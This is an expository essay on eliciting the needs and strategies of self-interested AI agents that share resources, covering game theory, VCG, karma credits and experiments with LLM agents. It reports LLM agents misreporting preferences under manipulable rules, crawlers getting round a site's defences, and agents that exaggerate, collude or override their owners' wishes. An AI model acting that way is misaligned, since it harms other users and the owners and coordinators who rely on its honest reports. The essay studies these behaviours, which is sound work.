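# Learning the strategies of self-interested AI agents and using them in decisions about shared resources

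## Many owners' agents drawing on one shared resource

An AI agent is software that makes decisions and acts for a person or organisation, called its owner (economists say "principal"). Most agents today run on a large language model (LLM), a program trained on very large amounts of text to write, plan and operate other software. Agents with different owners increasingly draw on the same limited resources, such as computing capacity, bandwidth, appointment slots or an online service that can answer only so many requests a minute. The platform, public body, computer cluster operator or automated system that sets the rules for a resource is its coordinator. The coordinator has to find out how the agents will behave, and then choose rules that still work when each agent pursues its owner's interest.

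*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses an online service as its example. Many AI assistants, each working for a different user, send requests to one API, the interface programs use to access the service. An assistant can send requests as fast as the service will take them, or it can hold back so that the service stays available. If too many send at full speed, the service slows down for everyone. The assistants do not know who the others are and have no channel for agreeing on fair use. They also decide too quickly and too often for users to approve each step. A user gives a general instruction and the assistant does the rest, so a human can realistically inspect only the assistant's overall policy.

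Real services have already had this kind of trouble, though the cases are messier than the illustration. In March 2025 SourceHut (2025), a site where programmers store and share code, reported that crawlers collecting data for LLMs were overloading it. Its operators blocked several cloud providers, including Google's and Microsoft's, and told legitimate users affected by the block to write in, explain their use and list their network addresses. The incident lasted a week, until SourceHut put a computational puzzle in front of every visitor who had not logged in. In June 2026 SourceHut (2026) said that the crawlers had returned and got round its usual defences. It switched off a large number of pages to keep the rest running, which affected ordinary users too. The operators identified the traffic themselves, but the crawling plainly disrupted the service for people who had no part in it.

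GitHub, a far larger site for the same purpose, went down for more than seven hours in August 2026. Monthly commits (recorded changes to code) had risen from 1.4 billion in April to 2.9 billion, according to Engadget's *GitHub says commits have doubled in the last four months*. GitHub blamed the outage on a component that failed to scale with the traffic. Its technology chief had written in April that agent-run work had "accelerated sharply", according to ITPro's *The GitHub outage explained*. This is weaker evidence of a conflict between users, because a service can fail under growing demand without anyone taking more than they need.

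Pricing can create conflict over a shared resource. PYMNTS's *Third-Party Agents Lose Access as Anthropic Tightens Claude Usage Rules* describes an agent that manages a mailbox overnight and, by morning, has used more computing than most subscribers use in a month, on a flat fee of $20. Another request costs the owner nothing, so the owner has no reason to limit the agent's use. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and is the coordinator here, tightened its rules in April 2026.

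### What a coordinator may want to know

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example that separates three easily confused things: what an agent needs, what it will do, and what its owner would want it to do. An automated assistant could reserve a table at every restaurant in town within minutes, leaving its owner to choose one later and cancel the rest. The agent needs one table but will book all of them. Some owners would be appalled to hear that forty restaurants were turning guests away on their account, and others would not mind.

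A need is the amount of the resource that serves the owner's purpose, how much that amount is worth, and how soon it is needed. A strategy is a complete plan for what the agent does in every situation it may meet, including after any action by the other agents. The owner's wish is what the owner would choose for the agent after seeing the strategy and its effects. Elicitation is any procedure a coordinator uses to learn an agent's needs or strategy, whether by asking, reading the agent's code, testing it, or watching it work.

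Knowing what an owner needs isn't enough to infer their agent's strategy, because different strategies can meet the same need. In the 2025 notice, SourceHut asked people who run automated tools to update an existing copy of a project instead of downloading a fresh one each time, and to let the site notify them of changes instead of checking repeatedly. The owner gets a current copy of the code either way, but the load on the server is very different.

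The coordinator also can't rely on the owner to say what the agent will do. Willis and colleagues assume that users give only a high-level direction, which the LLM interprets, and that the resulting strategy is typically opaque even to the user who deploys it. In their experiments, the direction is an attitude, either selfish or collective, and the LLM generates the strategy from it. An owner who said "look after my interests" may never have thought about what the agent should do when the service begins to slow down.

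### Two games

A social dilemma is a situation in which each party gains by acting selfishly but all are worse off if all do so. The smallest example is the Prisoner's Dilemma. *Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023) uses a version in which two players get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other player gets 0. Each player therefore gets more by defecting, whatever the other does (4 rather than 3, or 1 rather than 0), but if both act on this, they get 1 each instead of 3.

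Mutual defection here is a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies, one for each party, where no party can gain by changing its strategy alone. Such an equilibrium is stable, but it can leave every party much worse off than if they all changed strategies together.

Two larger games carry the idea over to groups, both in the form that Willis and colleagues give them. The public goods game has *n* agents. In each round an agent either contributes one unit to a common fund or keeps it. The fund grows by a factor *k* and everybody receives an equal share, contributor or not:

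payoff = *k* × (number of contributors) / *n*, plus 1 for an agent that keeps its unit.

With four agents and *k* = 2, each agent gets 2 per round if all contribute and 1 if none does. If three contribute and one free-rides, the free-rider gets 2.5 and the contributors get 1.5 each. An agent that contributes gives up one unit and gets back *k*/*n*, which is half a unit here, so it loses by contributing whenever *k* is smaller than *n*, whatever the others do. The loss grows with the size of the group. With 64 agents and the same *k*, a contributor gets back only 1/32 of a unit for each unit it gives, although the group as a whole still receives two.

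The public goods game has no memory: a bad round leaves no mark on what the next one can pay. The common-pool game adds that. A common-pool resource is one that many can draw on, where what one takes is lost to the others and overuse damages future supply. Let *S* be the stock at the start of a round and *K* the most that the resource can hold. Each agent has, in effect, a claim to an equal part *S*/*n*. An intensive user takes all of its part, and a restrained user takes half, *S*/2*n*. Whatever is left over, *S′*, then regrows:

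next stock = *S′* + 2*S′*(1 − *S′*/*K*), but never more than *K*.

If everyone is restrained when the stock is full, half of *K* remains and regrows to exactly *K*. If everyone is intensive, nothing remains, so the stock never regrows.

With four agents, a capacity of 16 and 20 rounds, each agent takes 2 per round under universal restraint and finishes with 40. If one agent instead uses the resource heavily throughout, it takes 4 in the first round and the other three take 2 each, which leaves 6. The stock then regrows to 6 + 12 × (1 − 6/16) = 13.5. In the second round the heavy user takes a quarter of that, about 3.4, the others take about 1.7 each, and the stock after regrowth is down to 12. It keeps falling, more and more slowly, to 7.4 in the last round. The heavy user finishes with about 46 and each of the others with about 23.

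The table gives the result for every number of permanently heavy users. Its last column is welfare efficiency, the total benefit to all parties rescaled so that 0 is the worst possible total and 1 is the best. The worst total is 16, which results when all four parties empty the resource in the first round. The best is 168, which results when all four hold back for 19 rounds and then take all they can in the twentieth, because there is no later round to save stock for.

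| Heavy users | Each heavy user earns | Each restrained user earns | Total | Welfare efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 40 | 160 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 46.1 | 23.1 | 115.4 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 12.5 | 6.2 | 37.4 | 0.14 |
| 3 | 6.2 | 3.1 | 21.6 | 0.04 |
| 4 | 4 | – | 16 | 0 |

Suppose owners can choose only between these two fixed plans. Universal restraint is not an equilibrium, since any one agent gains 6 by switching to heavy use. Having a single heavy user is an equilibrium, because that agent would lose by switching to restraint, and a second agent that switched to heavy use would drop from 23 to 12.5. Having four heavy users is also an equilibrium, because an agent that holds back alone gets 3.1 instead of 4. The game therefore has a coordination problem that the Prisoner's Dilemma lacks. Each owner wants to have the one heavy agent, but anonymous agents have no way to decide whose it will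 be. If all four try for it at once, each earns 4 and the resource is gone after one round.

The length of the game also matters. From round 13 on, the lone heavy user takes less per round than the 2 it would have had if everyone had shown restraint, because it has run down the stock. Its total is still ahead after 20 rounds, but the lead would be gone by about round 50.

Fixed plans are the simplest strategies, but most real strategies react to events. Conitzer and Oesterheld discuss grim trigger, which cooperates until somebody defects and then defects forever. When three grim trigger agents share the resource with the heavy user, they act in round one exactly like agents that always hold back. In round two they retaliate, the stock goes to zero, and the heavy user ends with about 7.4 instead of 46. A coordinator that had logged only the first round could not have told the two situations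 apart, which is the main reason to learn agents' strategies and not just record their use. The retaliation also hurts the three agents, which finish with about 5.4 each. They cannot aim it at the heavy user because they see only how many others held back.

Unlike a forest, an overloaded API regains its full capacity once the flood of requests stops, so it has no exact counterpart to the games' shrinking stock. The closest equivalent may be open access. After the crawlers came, anonymous visitors to SourceHut had to solve puzzles to read pages that had previously been open. Willis and colleagues say that having only two possible actions, fixed strategies and anonymous play limits how far their results generalize. The games are useful for showing which behavior the incentives favor, but much less useful for predicting how much load a particular service will receive.

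### Two conflicts

Agents that care about the common good can still need coordination, as an example from Conitzer and Oesterheld shows. Two agents jointly provide a service that is only as good as its weaker part. Both want quality nearly as much as the public does, but each also gets a small bonus for supplying the lower quality, and they split the bonus if they tie. On a scale from 0 to 7 with a bonus of 4, two agents that both supply quality 7 get 9 each. If one drops to 6, it gets 10. The other then does better at 5 than at 6, and the undercutting continues until both supply quality 0 and get 2 each, which is the only equilibrium. The bonus is large relative to this scale, but the same argument works on a much longer scale, where a bonus of 4 is trivial by comparison.

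The same game can represent two agents, each perfectly faithful to its own group of people, when the two groups' interests differ slightly. Hammond and colleagues argue more generally that aligning each agent with its owner does not prevent conflict if the owners' interests diverge.

A coordinator usually cannot redesign the agents. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Incentivizing Cooperation Among AI Agents* describes research that the foundation would like to fund. The foundation does not expect to fund work that needs control over how every agent is designed or trained, and it encourages applicants to say what kind of institution would set the rules. A code-hosting site would obviously set its own, but it is not obvious who would set them for all the restaurants in a town, where there may be no coordinator until somebody creates one.

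If there is a coordinator, its tasks come in a rough order. It first asks what the agents need, in a way that rewards honest answers. It then obtains their strategies and simulates them together, because a strategy that looks harmless alone may cause harm when hundreds of agents interact. It checks that the agents in use follow the strategies it studied. It also has to forecast which agents owners will choose once they see which ones earn most, since limits that suit today's agents may fail with next year's. It needs to do all of this before it can set limits and charges, or arrange contracts and penalties, and judge whether the outcome is fair to owners with weaker agents.

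All of these tasks involve a conflict between the agent and the group, as in both games, and a conflict between the agent and its owner, whose instructions it may misread or override. Reducing one conflict can worsen the other. In the four-agent example, when the other three agents hold back, an agent that also holds back gives up about 6 units of its owner's benefit and saves the others about 51 units in total. An agent trained to be considerate would make that trade without asking its owner. Some owners would welcome this, but an owner who pays for the agent's loyalty has some reason to object.

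## Asking agents what they need and making honest answers pay

If a coordinator divides a resource according to what agents say they need, every agent has a reason to exaggerate. Suppose three agents each need 50 units of computing capacity and only 100 are available. Under proportional rationing, each agent's share of the supply equals its share of the requests. If all three ask for 50, each gets 33.3. If one asks for 100 instead, it accounts for half of the 200 units requested and gets the 50 it needs, while the other two get 25 each.

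The other two can make the same calculation. Once all three ask for 100, each gets 33.3 again, but the coordinator can no longer tell an agent that needs 50 from one that needs 500. Nothing stops the next requests from reaching 1,000. An agent that stays honest gets less when the others exaggerate. One that needs 20 units while the others need 50 each would get 16.7 if all three were honest, but 9.1 if the others asked for 100 each.

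In economics, a mechanism is a rule that turns agents' reports into an allocation, and sometimes into payments. A mechanism is strategy-proof if no agent can gain by misreporting, whatever the others report. Proportional rationing is not strategy-proof.

### Why asking directly costs nothing in theory

A coordinator can ask agents what they need, or it can hold an auction or let them haggle and infer their needs from what they do. By the revelation principle, the indirect methods gain nothing over asking in theory. For any equilibrium of any mechanism, there is a direct mechanism, in which agents report their private information, that produces the same outcome and has honest reporting as an equilibrium.

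The proof constructs the direct version from the original procedure. Suppose two agents bid for one slot, and the higher bidder wins and pays its own bid. Each knows its own value for the slot but knows only that the other's is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. In equilibrium each bids half its value, so an agent with a value of 60 bids 30. The coordinator can instead ask agents for their values and bid half of each report on the agent's behalf. If the agent reports 60, it gets the same result as before. Reporting 50 amounts to bidding 25, which the agent could have done in the original auction but had no reason to do. If each original strategy was best whatever the others did, the direct version is strategy-proof.

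The principle narrows the search for a good rule. For example, Li and Qiu (2026), in *Allocating Resources under Strategic Misrepresentation*, consider only direct mechanisms when they look for the best way to share scarce items among applicants who can exaggerate. But the principle doesn't supply the rule itself. Halving the report is right for two bidders with those particular beliefs. With three bidders the right fraction is two thirds, and a coordinator that is wrong about the beliefs will apply the wrong fraction.

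### Charging each agent for what it costs the others

The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) mechanism, which three economists developed between 1961 and 1973, works without any knowledge of agents' beliefs. The coordinator collects the reported values and picks the allocation with the highest total. It then charges each agent the loss that its presence causes the others:

payment = (best total the others could get without this agent) − (total the others get with it).

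Take two identical slots and three agents, A, B and C, that value a slot at 10, 7 and 4. A and B win.

| Agent | Value of a slot | Others' best total without it | Others' total with it | Pays | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 7 + 4 = 11 | 7 | 4 | 6 |
| B | 7 | 10 + 4 = 14 | 10 | 4 | 3 |
| C | 4 | 10 + 7 = 17 | 17 | 0 | 0 |

Both winners pay 4, the value of the slot to the agent they keep out. B cannot lower its price by reporting less, because it still pays 4 if it reports anything above 4, and below that it loses the slot and a net gain of 3. Reporting more doesn't help B either, since it already has a slot. C could win by reporting more than 7, but it would then displace B and pay 7 for a slot worth 4 to it. *Optimal Auction Design for Dynamic Stochastic Environments* (2025) applies the same reasoning to buyers who arrive over time. An overbid there changes the result only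 when the cut-off price is above what the item is worth to the bidder.

In general, an agent's net gain is its own value for the allocation minus its payment. Substituting the payment formula gives the agent's own value, plus everyone else's reported value, minus a number the agent cannot influence. The agent therefore wants the coordinator to maximize the sum of its true value and the others' reports, which the coordinator does if the agent reports truthfully.

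A flat price equal to the highest losing bid can replace VCG when each agent wants one slot, but it can reward an agent that wants more for understating its needs. Suppose A wants two slots, valuing the first at 10 and the second at 9. At a flat price, A wins both and pays 7 for each, a net gain of 5. If A pretends to want only one, the price falls to 4 and its gain rises to 6. Under VCG, A would pay 11 for both and gain 8, so it would no longer benefit from hiding the second need. With a single slot and single-slot bidders, both rules reduce to the second-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid.

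*Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (2025) lists two advantages of VCG besides truthfulness. An honest agent never ends up worse off than if it had not taken part, and honest reports lead to the best total outcome.

### Where the guarantee stops

Strategy-proofness protects only against an agent lying alone. If A pays C 1 unit to report a value of zero, the slots cost nothing, so A saves 4 and C gains 1. The allocation is still the right one here, but collusion can also make the allocation worse. Suppose agent D values both slots together at 10 and one alone at nothing, while E and F value one slot each at 4. If all three report honestly, D wins and pays 8. If E and F each report 10, they win and each pays zero, because the other agents' best reported total is 10 whether or not that agent takes part. The total true value falls from 10 to 8. An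 owner who runs both E and F can do this alone, and software agents are easy to duplicate.

The argument also assumes that each agent has one definite value to report. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) contains a theorem that, when agents' preferences depend on their prompts, every payment scheme has some assignment of prompts under which at least one agent does better by misreporting. The theorem doesn't establish how often such assignments occur. How much the result matters also depends on whose value counts as the true one. If the agent's owner has a fixed value for the slot, reporting it honestly is still best for the owner under VCG. If the prompt's wording leads the agent to report a different value, the fault is in the agent rather than the payment scheme.

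Finding the best allocation can take too long when there are many agents and interlocking requests, but using an approximate answer weakens the incentive to be honest. *Truthful and Trustworthy IoT AI Agents via Immediate-Penalty Enforcement* (2025) derives a fine that restores this incentive in an auction with both buyers and sellers. Let α be the quality of the approximation (1 is exact), *C* the most that one agent can contribute to the total, and ρ the chance of catching a lie. Honesty is an equilibrium if the fine exceeds (1 − α)*C*/ρ. With α = 0.9, *C* = 20 and ρ = 0.25, the fine must exceed 8. A coordinator can often see afterward how long a job ran, but it is much harder to check how much the job mattered to its owner. Agents report that value under VCG, so ρ may be close to zero for those reports.

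Using money is also a problem in itself. *A self-contained karma economy for the dynamic allocation of common resources* (Elokda, Bolognani and colleagues, 2022) points to public resistance to surge pricing for rides, road tolls and charges for faster internet traffic. Surge pricing often gives the ride to whoever can afford it, though in principle a price sends it to whoever needs it most.

### Doing without money

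In theory, giving up payments greatly limits the choice of strategy-proof rules. According to the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, if a rule can select any of three or more outcomes and agents may rank those outcomes in any order, the only strategy-proof rule is a dictatorship, in which one agent's ranking decides. Suppose nine agents vote on when a service will close for maintenance. Four prefer the night, three the morning, and two the evening with the morning as second choice. If everyone votes honestly, the night wins. The two evening voters do better by voting for the morning, which then wins by five to four. Under the theorem's conditions, every rule other than dictatorship has some case where misreporting helps. Payments can avoid this problem because they restrict preferences. Everyone would rather pay less, and the coordinator can measure how much they want other things against that.

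Other restrictions also help. Elokda and colleagues mention single-peaked preferences, where each agent has an ideal amount and likes an allocation less the further it is from that amount. The opening example fits this description, and giving every agent the same cap solves it. If the needs are 20, 50 and 50, the coordinator gives the first agent its 20 and the others 40 each. An agent at the cap gains nothing by asking for more, and one below the cap already has what it wants. But the coordinator learns only amounts, so an agent with a medical emergency gets the same 40 units as an agent with a routine backup.

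Applicants could instead support their claims with evidence. Li and Qiu study evidence that an applicant can inflate at a cost, and find that a sharp cut-off encourages wasteful inflation. Suppose a slot is worth 1 to every applicant, each point of inflation costs 0.05, and everyone who scores 60 gets a slot. Anyone with a true score between 40 and 60 can gain by inflating to 60. If the chance of a slot instead rises steadily from zero at 50 points to certainty at 70, each extra point adds at most 0.05 to the chance and costs 0.05, so inflating gains nothing. Some slots go to slightly less deserving applicants, but Li and Qiu find that some randomization of this kind is worth it when many applicants compete. The problem is harder when an agent can write a convincing justification with almost no effort. If each point cost only 0.01, the chance would have to rise over 100 points to keep inflation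 from being profitable, and the evidence would barely affect who gets a slot.

### Credits that agents save for urgent needs

When agents return to the same resource again and again, a coordinator can compensate them with credits toward future access, which Elokda and colleagues call karma. Whenever two agents want the same thing, each submits a sealed bid no larger than its karma balance. The higher bid wins, and a coin toss settles ties. The winner gives the karma it bid either to the loser or to a pool that the coordinator shares out among everyone. Agents can't buy karma with money, so they usually build up a balance by giving way.

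In this short example with made-up bids, two agents, A and B, start with 10 credits each and pay each other. An agent that goes without the resource suffers a loss of 1 in an ordinary round and 10 in an urgent one.

| Round | A's need | B's need | A bids | B bids | Winner | A's balance after | B's balance after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ordinary | ordinary | 2 | 1 | A | 8 | 12 |
| 2 | urgent | ordinary | 6 | 1 | A | 2 | 18 |
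| 3 | ordinary | ordinary | 0 | 1 | B | 3 | 17 |
| 4 | ordinary | urgent | 1 | 6 | B | 9 | 11 |

Each agent wins twice and neither loses an urgent round, so the four losses add up to 4. If the agents had strictly taken turns, starting with A, A would have lost its urgent round and the total would have been 13. Coin tosses would also have given a total of 13 on average. An agent that exaggerates its need can also run short of credits later. If A had bid all 10 credits in the first round, it would have had none left for its urgent round and would have lost to B's bid of 1.

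This mechanism isn't strategy-proof. Credits are worth nothing outside the system, and their value inside it depends on the agent's balance and how urgent it expects its future needs to be, so a bid never reveals urgency exactly. Elokda and colleagues argue that this matters less than it seems, provided that self-interested bidding still sends the resource to the more urgent agent. They prove that an equilibrium exists for a large population with random pairings, then compute it for agents whose urgency is usually 1 and rarely 10. In this equilibrium, agents bid sparingly and raise their bids when their need is urgent. They bid zero to save up when they are short of credits and expect an urgent need soon.

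In simulations with 200 agents and 1,000 encounters each, bidding with credits came close to the efficiency of an all-knowing dictator who always serves the more urgent agent, and it shared access far more evenly. This depended on the agents caring about the future, because agents that care only about the present bid all their credits every time. If winners pay losers directly, one agent at a time then ends up with all the credits, and the outcome is no better than a coin toss. Sharing the payments among all agents avoids this and did better at every level of patience Elokda and colleagues tried, but someone has to manage the pool of payments. They leave open whether agents that learn as they go would find this equilibrium.

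AI agents may not meet the condition about the future. An agent that exists for a single task has no use for savings, so the balance would have to belong to its owner. Owners must also be unable to gain extra credits by opening new accounts. In *Dynamic Resource Allocation with Karma*, Elokda, Bolognani and colleagues (2024) add that credits suit allocations that recur often, have no foreseeable end and involve something people don't want to sell. *A Vision for Trustworthy, Fair, and Efficient Socio-Technical Control using Karma Economies* (2025) extends the scheme to several identical places at once, with every winner paying the lowest winning bid. Food banks in the United States already use a similar currency to bid for donated food.

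### Whether LLM agents report honestly

An agent can't gain by lying under a strategy-proof rule, but it has to recognise this, and people often don't. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino, 2026) tests whether LLM agents do better than people under matching rules, which assign places without using money. Five agents applied for places with five others, each of which ranked the applicants in its own order of priority. Every agent knew everyone's preferences, which makes manipulation easiest. The experiment used two models (GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash), five sets of preferences and three scenarios (jobs, high schools and nurseries), with 100 trials for each combination. An applicant counted as truthful if the ranking it submitted matched the one in its instructions.

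The five rules differ in how much they punish an honest first choice:

- Random serial dictatorship lets applicants choose in a random order, each taking the best place left.
- Deferred acceptance has applicants apply down their lists while each place holds on to its best applicant so far. Nothing is final until the end, so an early rejection does no harm.
- The Boston mechanism makes each acceptance final at once. An applicant that fails to get a popular first choice may find its second choice gone.
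- Top trading cycles lets applicants trade priorities. Each points to its favorite place, each place points to its top-priority applicant, and everyone in a closed loop gets what they point to.
- Efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance looks for applicants that held a place for a while, kept someone else out and then lost it anyway. It removes those applications and runs the procedure again.

| Mechanism | Strategy-proof for applicants | Truthful LLM agents | Truthful human subjects |
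|---|---|---|---|
| Random serial dictatorship | yes | 99–100% | 40–60% |
| Deferred acceptance | yes | 95% | about 55% |
| Efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance | no | 87% | about 70% |
| Top trading cycles | yes | mostly 70–90% with Gemini | 56–96% |
| Boston | no | lowest of the five | many misreport |

The two rows on deferred acceptance give the fairest comparison between LLM agents and people, because Hoshino and colleagues reused the preferences and instructions from an earlier experiment with people. The other human figures come from studies with different set-ups. LLM agents told the truth more often than people under both versions of deferred acceptance. They were more truthful under the original version, which is strategy-proof, than under the adjusted version, which is not, whereas people were more truthful under the adjusted version.

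Top trading cycles was an exception to this pattern. Although it is strategy-proof, Gemini was more truthful under the adjusted version of deferred acceptance, while GPT-5.2 was more truthful under top trading cycles. Hoshino and colleagues suggest that agents either failed to follow the complicated procedure or looked for a beneficial misreport where none existed, but their experiment couldn't distinguish between these explanations. The results under the other rules are consistent with both. Misreporting often helped agents under the Boston mechanism, where the advantage is easy to see, and often hurt them under the adjusted version, where the advantage is harder to see. GPT-5.2 ran at its default setting, without extended reasoning before it answered, so a model that reasons for longer might do better.

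Agents were also about four percentage points less truthful when the scenario cast them as job seekers than as students or parents, although the rules and preferences were identical. Some agents mentioned the mechanism's name, or that honesty was the dominant strategy, when the prompt contained neither, presumably because they had met these textbook rules in training. A coordinator can benefit by using a well-documented rule, but high honesty under a famous rule is weaker evidence of how honest agents will be under a new one.

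The matching rules produced stable results more often than open bargaining, even though agents were not always honest. Deferred acceptance produced a stable result, in which no applicant and place would both prefer each other to their current matches, in at least 86% of trials in every setting. When agents negotiated freely with randomly assigned partners, the results were stable in at most 60% of trials in any setting.

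Bidding in auctions also depends on the model. Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, ran a VCG auction of one item among three bidders who valued it at 40, 65 and 90. They ran 30 trials with each of two models. As the bidder with the value of 90, Llama 4 Scout bid 90 every time. The smaller Llama 3.1 8B did so only once, and its other winning bids ranged from 75 to 100. The bidder with the highest value won all 60 auctions, so a coordinator that looked only at who won would have seen no difference between the models.

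The 3.3% figure makes the smaller model's bidding look worse than it was. On average it bid less than one unit below its true value, and any bid above 65 would have won at the same price against honest rivals. The errors did no harm because the top two values were far apart. Against a rival with a value of 80, a bid of 75 would have lost an item that the agent should have won. Two models from one family and a single set of values can't establish how common such errors are. Albayaydh and Zhao also tried to have three agents divide five tasks fairly. Only 1 of 24 trials succeeded, and the experimental conditions did not differ as planned. They report it as a failed experiment, and it provides no evidence about fairness in either direction.

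*InfoBid* (2025) suggests that missing information may matter as much as the model. Its LLM bidders in second-price auctions bid exactly their estimated value when they had full information, but some deviated from it when they had only partial information. In explaining their bids, they rarely considered competitors, which is correct in this kind of auction but would be a mistake in one where winners pay their own bids.

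### Requests that arrive over time

A computing cluster usually has to accept or refuse each job on arrival, without knowing whether a more valuable one will come later. In *Strategyproof Deep Reinforcement Learning for Online Resource Allocation*, Dehghan, Stein and colleagues (2026) train a neural network to make these decisions while keeping the process strategy-proof. They build the network so that reporting a higher value never lowers a job's chance of being accepted, and reporting a longer duration or larger demand never raises it. Whoever submitted an accepted job pays the lowest value they could have reported and still had it accepted.

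Suppose a job is worth 20 to its owner, needs two processors for three hours, and would be accepted at any reported value of 12 or more. The owner pays 12. Reporting 30 would not change the price, and reporting 10 would get the job rejected. Overstating the duration can only raise the threshold. Understating it may lower the threshold, but the job then runs out of time and the owner pays for unfinished work. The guarantee that lying never helps the owner comes from the network's structure and the payment rule, so it holds however well or badly the network has learned.

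In a test with four kinds of resource, the network achieved 97.8% of an upper bound on total value that was calculated with full knowledge of the future. An earlier strategy-proof method, which weighs each factor separately, reached 93.8%, and first-come, first-served reached 89.0%. Dehghan and colleagues chose this test because the earlier method cannot represent the best decisions in it. The earlier method remained competitive on simpler problems.

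Their proof treats each job as a separate party that cares only about its own place. An agent that returns every hour also cares how its current report affects later prices. *Bring Your Own Objective* (2026), a paper on sharing a datacenter's network, proves that an agent in repeated second-price auctions can do no better than bid what winning the current round is worth to it, assuming that no bidder's actions affect future prices. That assumption is plausible for one small user among thousands, but much less so for a user that takes a quarter of the supply.

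*Efficiency, Feasibility, and Incentive-Awareness in Constrained Online Resource Allocation* (Dai, Golrezaei and Jaillet, 2025) addresses the harder case, where one agent can move the price. Coordinators with a long-term limit, such as an energy budget, often use an internal price that rises when consumption runs ahead of plan. Standard methods adjust this price after every round, so agents can inflate or withhold requests now to get a better price later. In simulations, agents that learned by trial and error misreported under the standard method.

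Dai and colleagues combine three remedies for lying. A VCG-style payment removes the gain from lying in the current round. The coordinator also freezes the internal price for long stretches, so that a lie takes time to affect it, and makes some allocations at random so that misreporting causes an immediate loss. Slower price changes would normally waste capacity, so the best version of their method predicts demand instead of only reacting to it. Its total shortfall against the best possible allocation grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds. Ignoring constants and smaller factors, that is about 100 units over 10,000 rounds, or 1% of a unit per round. This is close to the best any method can guarantee, even with honest agents. In the resulting equilibrium, reports are nearly truthful. The proof also relies on agents discounting later gains, and a very patient agent has more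 reason to accept a loss today for a better price next month.

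## Asking agents for their strategy before they act

Even if an agent reports its needs honestly, the coordinator may be unable to predict what will happen, because the agent's behavior may depend on what the others do. Suppose four agents play the public goods game for 20 rounds with a growth factor of 2. One never contributes. The other three contribute in the first round, and after that only if enough of the other agents contributed in the previous round. If two is enough, each of the three sees the other two contributing, so they all continue to the end and the group earns 140. If three are required, they all stop after the first round and the group earns 83, barely more than the 80 it would earn if nobody contributed. The agents' needs and first moves are the same in both cases.

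### From questionnaires to programs

Economists collect such plans with the strategy method, which the economist Reinhard Selten proposed in 1967. Participants state in advance what they would do in every situation that could arise, and the experimenter carries out the answer for the situation that does arise. In 2001 Urs Fischbacher, Simon Gächter and Ernst Fehr used it in a one-round public goods game. Each member of a group of four had 20 tokens. They each chose a fixed amount to contribute and also filled in a table showing how much they would give for each average contribution by the other three, from 0 to 20. The experimenters picked one member at random and used that member's table to set their contribution, while the other three gave their fixed amounts. Because anyone's table might be used, a careless answer could cost money.

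About a third of the participants were free-riders, who entered zero in every row. Half were conditional cooperators, who gave more the more the others gave. Watching people play one round could not have reliably separated these groups, because a conditional cooperator who expected little from the others might also contribute zero.

The answers hold only for the game the agents were asked about, though. Baader, Gächter and colleagues (2022), in *Social Preferences and the Variability of Conditional Cooperation*, had people play eight versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma in which one player moves first and the other responds. Few second movers matched the first player's choice in all eight versions. Most changed their strategy as the payoffs changed. A coordinator that asks how agents would respond to crowding at one price should not assume they would respond the same way at another.

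A table also becomes impractical once the game repeats. With four agents and two possible actions, each agent can see zero, one, two or three others cooperating in a round, so a complete table for seven rounds has 5,461 entries, and one for 20 rounds has about 367 billion. A program of a few lines can cover every entry. Around 1980 the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited people to submit such programs for tournaments of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, in which every program played every other. The winner was tit for tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move.

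People who can't program can still design an agent if the form is simple enough. In *Delegation to autonomous agents promotes cooperation in collective-risk dilemmas*, Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues (2021) gave each member of a group of six 40 units of money. In each of ten rounds, a member could pay 0, 2 or 4 into a common account. If the account reached 120 by the end, everyone kept what they had left. Otherwise, they had a 90% chance of losing it all. Some participants chose one of five ready-made agents to play for them. Others configured an agent by setting five numbers: its first payment, a threshold, and what to pay when the other five members' last payments totalled less than, exactly, or more than the threshold.

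Five numbers per agent are enough to calculate what a group will do, but the result is not always obvious from reading them. Suppose an agent pays 2 in the first round. In each later round, it pays 4 if the others paid less than 10 in total in the previous round, 2 if they paid exactly 10, and nothing if they paid more. Six of these agents pay 12 a round and reach the target of 120 exactly after ten rounds. If one is replaced with an agent that never pays, the other five pay a total of 10 in the first round. Each then responds to the others having paid less than 10, so the group pays 20 in the second round, nothing in the third, and continues to alternate between the two. The group finishes with 110. The strategy is designed to make up for free-riders, but it fails here because all five copies react at once.

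In the experiment, 13 of 15 groups with ready-made agents and 7 of 8 groups with configured agents reached the target, compared with 8 of 12 groups of people playing for themselves in an earlier experiment. Domingos and colleagues attribute the difference to delegation, which makes people decide on a plan in advance, but with so few groups it could easily be chance. They also cite negotiation experiments in which the agents people designed behaved more like the self-interested players of game theory than people do when they negotiate in person. A submitted strategy is therefore better evidence of how the agent will act than of how its owner would act in person.

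### Having the model write the plan

The owner of an LLM agent usually gives it a short instruction, and the model works out the strategy. One way to study that strategy is to describe the situation to the model each round and ask for its next move. Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2025) did this in *FAIRGAME* with four models in five languages and found that outcomes varied with the model, the language and the personality assigned to the agent. Asking for single moves reveals only one path through the game, not the full plan, and it requires many calls to a model. A single 20-round game with 64 agents takes 1,280. Models asked for single moves have also failed to detect simple patterns, such as an opponent copying their last move.

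Willis and colleagues instead have the model commit to a strategy before play begins:

1. They give the model the rules, the payoff formula and some worked examples. They also tell it that the players are anonymous, cannot communicate, and see only how many others cooperated in each round.
2. They ask for a strategy in plain words that fits one adjective. Four adjectives make up the "collective" attitude (altruistic, benevolent, collective, prosocial) and four the "selfish" one (individualistic, opportunistic, self-interested, selfish). The model must say exactly when it cooperates and what it does in the first and last rounds.
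3. In a second call, the same model turns the description into a Python program that takes the history of the game and returns an action.
4. They check that the program runs without errors on a set of sample histories. If it fails, the model writes new code from the same description. A program that runs but contains bad strategic logic stays in, because a real owner's agent could have the same fault.
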